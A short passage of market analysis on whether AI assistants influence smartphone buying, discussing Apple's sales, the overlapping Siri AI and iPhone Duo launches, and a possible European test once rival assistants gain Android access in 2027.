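The 2026 data can't distinguish between the two remaining explanations for Apple's strength. Buyers may care about things no assistant supplies, such as cameras, design and the messaging apps their friends use. Or they may not yet have used an assistant that does enough to change what they want from a phone. Apple's next year of results will be harder to interpret than the last, because Siri AI and the iPhone Duo, Apple's first folding phone, arrived at almost the same time and either could raise sales.

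Europe should provide a cleaner test after August 2027, when other companies' assistants are due to get much the same access to Android as Gemini has. If assistants affect which phone people buy, Apple should start to lose share in Europe compared with countries where Android stays closed to rival assistants. Makers' percentage margins will be hard to interpret until memory prices settle, so the prices of comparable phones and the share of owners who buy the same brand again will be more useful measures.
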